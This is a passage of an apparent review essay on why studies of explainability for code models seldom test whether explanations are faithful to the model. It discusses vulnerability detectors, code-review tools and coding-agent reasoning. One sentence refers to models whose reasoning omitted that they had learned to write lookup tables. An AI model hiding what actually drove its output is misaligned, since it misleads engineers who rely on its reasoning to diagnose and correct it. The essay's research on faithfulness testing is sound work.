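The best-supported reason is that substitutes are easy to get. BigVul, which Cao and colleagues found is often used for vulnerability detection, includes reference lines along with the functions, though some of those lines are wrong. A questionnaire takes more work but requires no access to the model. Researchers use these substitutes far more often than tests of faithfulness, as shown by the counts of 20 studies against 8, and of 34 that relied on anecdotes or users alone.

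Many of these researchers wanted to help programmers find bugs, and overlap with the vulnerable lines is a reasonable measure for that purpose. The counts don't show that they chose it for convenience. However, it is a mistake to read the overlap score as evidence about the model.

Incentives may also play a part, although this is an inference. About 79% of the studies in the larger review propose a new technique, and only one is a replication. Nearly 60% do not compare their method with any baseline. Someone who has just built an explainer has little to gain from comparing it with randomly chosen lines, since several published explainers have done worse than random selection.

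### Tests that disagree

Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and the ranking can change with how a researcher removes code. A research team might reasonably decide that a score so sensitive to arbitrary choices isn't worth reporting. Journal reviewers also have no standard test to require.

All this is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that disagreement between tests has discouraged anyone from checking faithfulness. It could have the opposite effect, because researchers with several tests available can report the one that favours their new method. The closest evidence is *Beyond Fidelity*, which advises against using fidelity, but because of its mismatch with the vulnerable lines rather than a conflict between two tests of faithfulness.

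### Long outputs and closed models

Review comments and whole programs are harder to test than a detector's verdict because they don't come with a single score. Cao and colleagues found that three tasks (defect prediction, vulnerability detection, and the detection of malware and anomalies) account for about 42% of explainability studies, and they suspect this is partly because all three are essentially yes-or-no classification. The gap between prose explanations and attributions in Le and Le's sample also gives some support to this reason. The evidence is indirect, though, because studies of long outputs also tend to be newer and to use closed models.

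Gao and colleagues explain some of their choices, which few papers do. For their experiment on trust in code review, they considered SHAP and LIME but decided against them, arguing that these methods apply mainly to smaller, accessible models and that developers would find the results hard to interpret. They instead asked GPT-4o to write its feedback before giving its recommendation, to make the two more likely to match. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

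Researchers can't compute gradients or intervene on activations in closed models, but they can still use SHAP, LIME and most tests that edit the input. For example, they can change a file and query GPT-4o again without its weights.

The code-review tool would have been fairly easy to test. Along with hundreds of words of feedback, it gave a recommendation to accept or reject, which is a label a researcher can track. The experiment used nine code changes, with an average of 7.7 items of feedback on each, and the detailed explanation stated how each item had affected the decision. These are about 70 claims about the model, and each suggests an experiment. For example, if the explanation gives an unhandled empty list as one reason for rejecting a change, a researcher can add the missing check, leave everything else alone and run the tool again.

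A single repair might not reverse a decision that rested on eight complaints, so the researcher would also have to repair several at once and include some harmless edits as controls. Even so, the whole test would need a few hundred runs at most, which is not a prohibitive amount of effort. Gao and colleagues describe checking that the output contained all the requested parts and was accurate about the code. Those checks were sensible for preparing material for a study of trust, but they did not test faithfulness.

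### Cost

Cao and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP require so much computation that they are usually limited to simpler problems with few features. Testing an explanation can take more computation than producing it. If a researcher compares each explanation with 50 random selections of code, measures both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and uses two ways of removing code, the test takes 51 × 2 × 2 = 204 runs per function, or 204,000 for a thousand functions.

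This probably takes hours on one graphics card for a classifier the size of CodeBERT. A language model that writes a page of reasoning before each verdict, and needs perhaps 20 runs per version because its answers vary, would have to write over four million pages. That much computation is a good reason not to run a large ablation study on a model that reasons at length, but it doesn't justify skipping the test on the small detectors that make up much of this literature, or on a large model with a few dozen well-chosen functions.

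The arithmetic shows the resources a faithfulness test would require, but it does not establish that researchers skip the test for that reason. Neither review reports a study that planned such a test and dropped it because it required too many resources.

### Several meanings of "faithful"

The word itself may be part of the problem. Besides the meaning that matters here, papers on code models use it in at least three others:

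- An explanation is free of invention. Lu and colleagues called models largely faithful to the code because they seldom made up variables or function calls.
- An explanation respects what the program does. Shuvo's thesis calls a chain faithful when it follows the program's control and data flow.
- A model attends to what people attend to. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which the attention of code models differed from that of programmers, and they call this a "faithfulness violation". Elsewhere in the same review, faithfulness means fidelity to the model.

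An explanation can satisfy all three and still misrepresent the model. For example, it might attribute a prediction to the unchecked `strcpy` when the detector relied on the name `parse_header`.

Some researchers also test faithfulness under other names. Warnecke and colleagues call their measure "descriptive accuracy", Wang and colleagues call the features they look for "wheat", and the larger review classifies such measures under "correctness". A literature search for "faithfulness" could easily miss all of this work while returning papers that use the word for something else.

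"Faithfulness" is well documented to have several meanings, but we can only guess how this affects testing. One likely effect is that reviewers see a high score for something called faithfulness and consider the matter settled, so nobody checks whether renaming the function changes the model's verdict. Authors could easily prevent this by stating what the explanation is supposed to be faithful to.

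### What ratings measure

User studies of explanations are valuable for learning how people work with a tool, but their questions don't measure faithfulness. After each version of the code-review tool, Gao and colleagues asked participants to rate seven statements, including that the system works well, is reliable, and does better than a novice. None of the statements is about why the tool made its recommendation.

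Participants trusted the version with highlights and detailed reasons significantly more than the version with no explanation, but not significantly more than any other version. Trust was 3.99 with the highlights and 3.77 with review comments alone, a difference that could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the highlights increased trust.

One of the seven statements was that the system's outputs are very predictable. If *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is right that faithful explanations let people anticipate a model's behaviour, such explanations should increase agreement with this statement. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. This is weak evidence, because 34 people are too few to detect a small effect, and they rated how predictable the tool felt without predicting anything. A better test would have participants predict the tool's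 recommendation on edited code.

In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 people about the reasoning that coding agents display while they work. A coding agent is a language model that can read and change a project's files and run tools. Of the participants, 26 came from a technology company and 10 from a university. Each read one prepared example of a request, the agent's reasoning and its answer. The researchers interviewed four of the participants after the survey.

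Participants valued the reasoning for transparency and trust, but many didn't read it. They found it too long or too technical, and one said the agent seemed to be "talking to itself". Several looked at it mainly when something had gone wrong. One engineer found it a nuisance when the agent's output was correct but an important tool when the output contained errors.

Faithfulness matters most when an engineer reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it broke a program, because she will change her prompt or instructions based on what she reads. If the reasoning omits what led to the error, as it did in the models that learned to write lookup tables, she may fix something that had no effect on it. The survey could not detect this problem because participants had no way to check whether the reasoning they read had produced the answer.

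Catalan and colleagues mention that other researchers disagree about whether chains of thought are faithful, but their own study is about how people experience them. One of their design proposals does depend on faithfulness. They suggest an interface in which a programmer selects a statement in the agent's reasoning and sees the code that resulted from it. The interface would be accurate only if the statement caused the code. Links drawn by matching similar words would look convincing whether or not it did. Editing the statement and letting the agent continue would test the causal link.

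### When a useful explanation is enough

Some researchers doubt that developers need faithful explanations. Cao and colleagues argue for judging explanations in software engineering by their practical use. Le and Le want more validation, but they cite a study of code smells (signs of poor design) as evidence that explanations work best when they match how developers think, even if their causal accuracy is limited.

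About a fifth of the studies in the larger review draw on expert knowledge for their explanations. Some name the type of weakness or describe the vulnerability, and others find similar problems that programmers have discussed online. Much of this information is about the code and is useful regardless of how the detector arrived at its prediction.

This view is right for someone working through a list of alerts, as the running example shows. If a reviewer of the `parse_header` alert is given the unfaithful explanation, which highlights the unchecked copy, she finds the overflow and repairs it. The faithful explanation highlights the function's name, so she would probably dismiss the alert as nonsense and leave a real vulnerability in place. Correctness matters more than faithfulness to a programmer who can check the explanation against the code and will act only on what she finds there.

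The same goes for a student learning about buffer overflows, or a developer who wants a summary of a function that a model has written. The tool should present the text as a description of the code, not as the model's reason, as *X-LocVul* does by disclaiming any causal explanation. It then does not need a faithfulness test, because it makes no claim about the model.

The argument fails when people use an explanation to decide something they can't check in the code at hand, such as which detector to adopt, how far to trust it when it raises no alert, or what to change in its training data.

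Audits also belong in this group. Le and Le want explanations to be part of the evidence for certifying software in regulated fields such as medicine, though they describe their scheme as a blueprint that nobody has yet validated. An auditor who reads that a detector cleared a function because its copies are bounded will assume that the detector would have flagged an unbounded copy. If the detector had actually relied on the function's name, the explanation would mislead the auditor about the detector, even though the copies are bounded.
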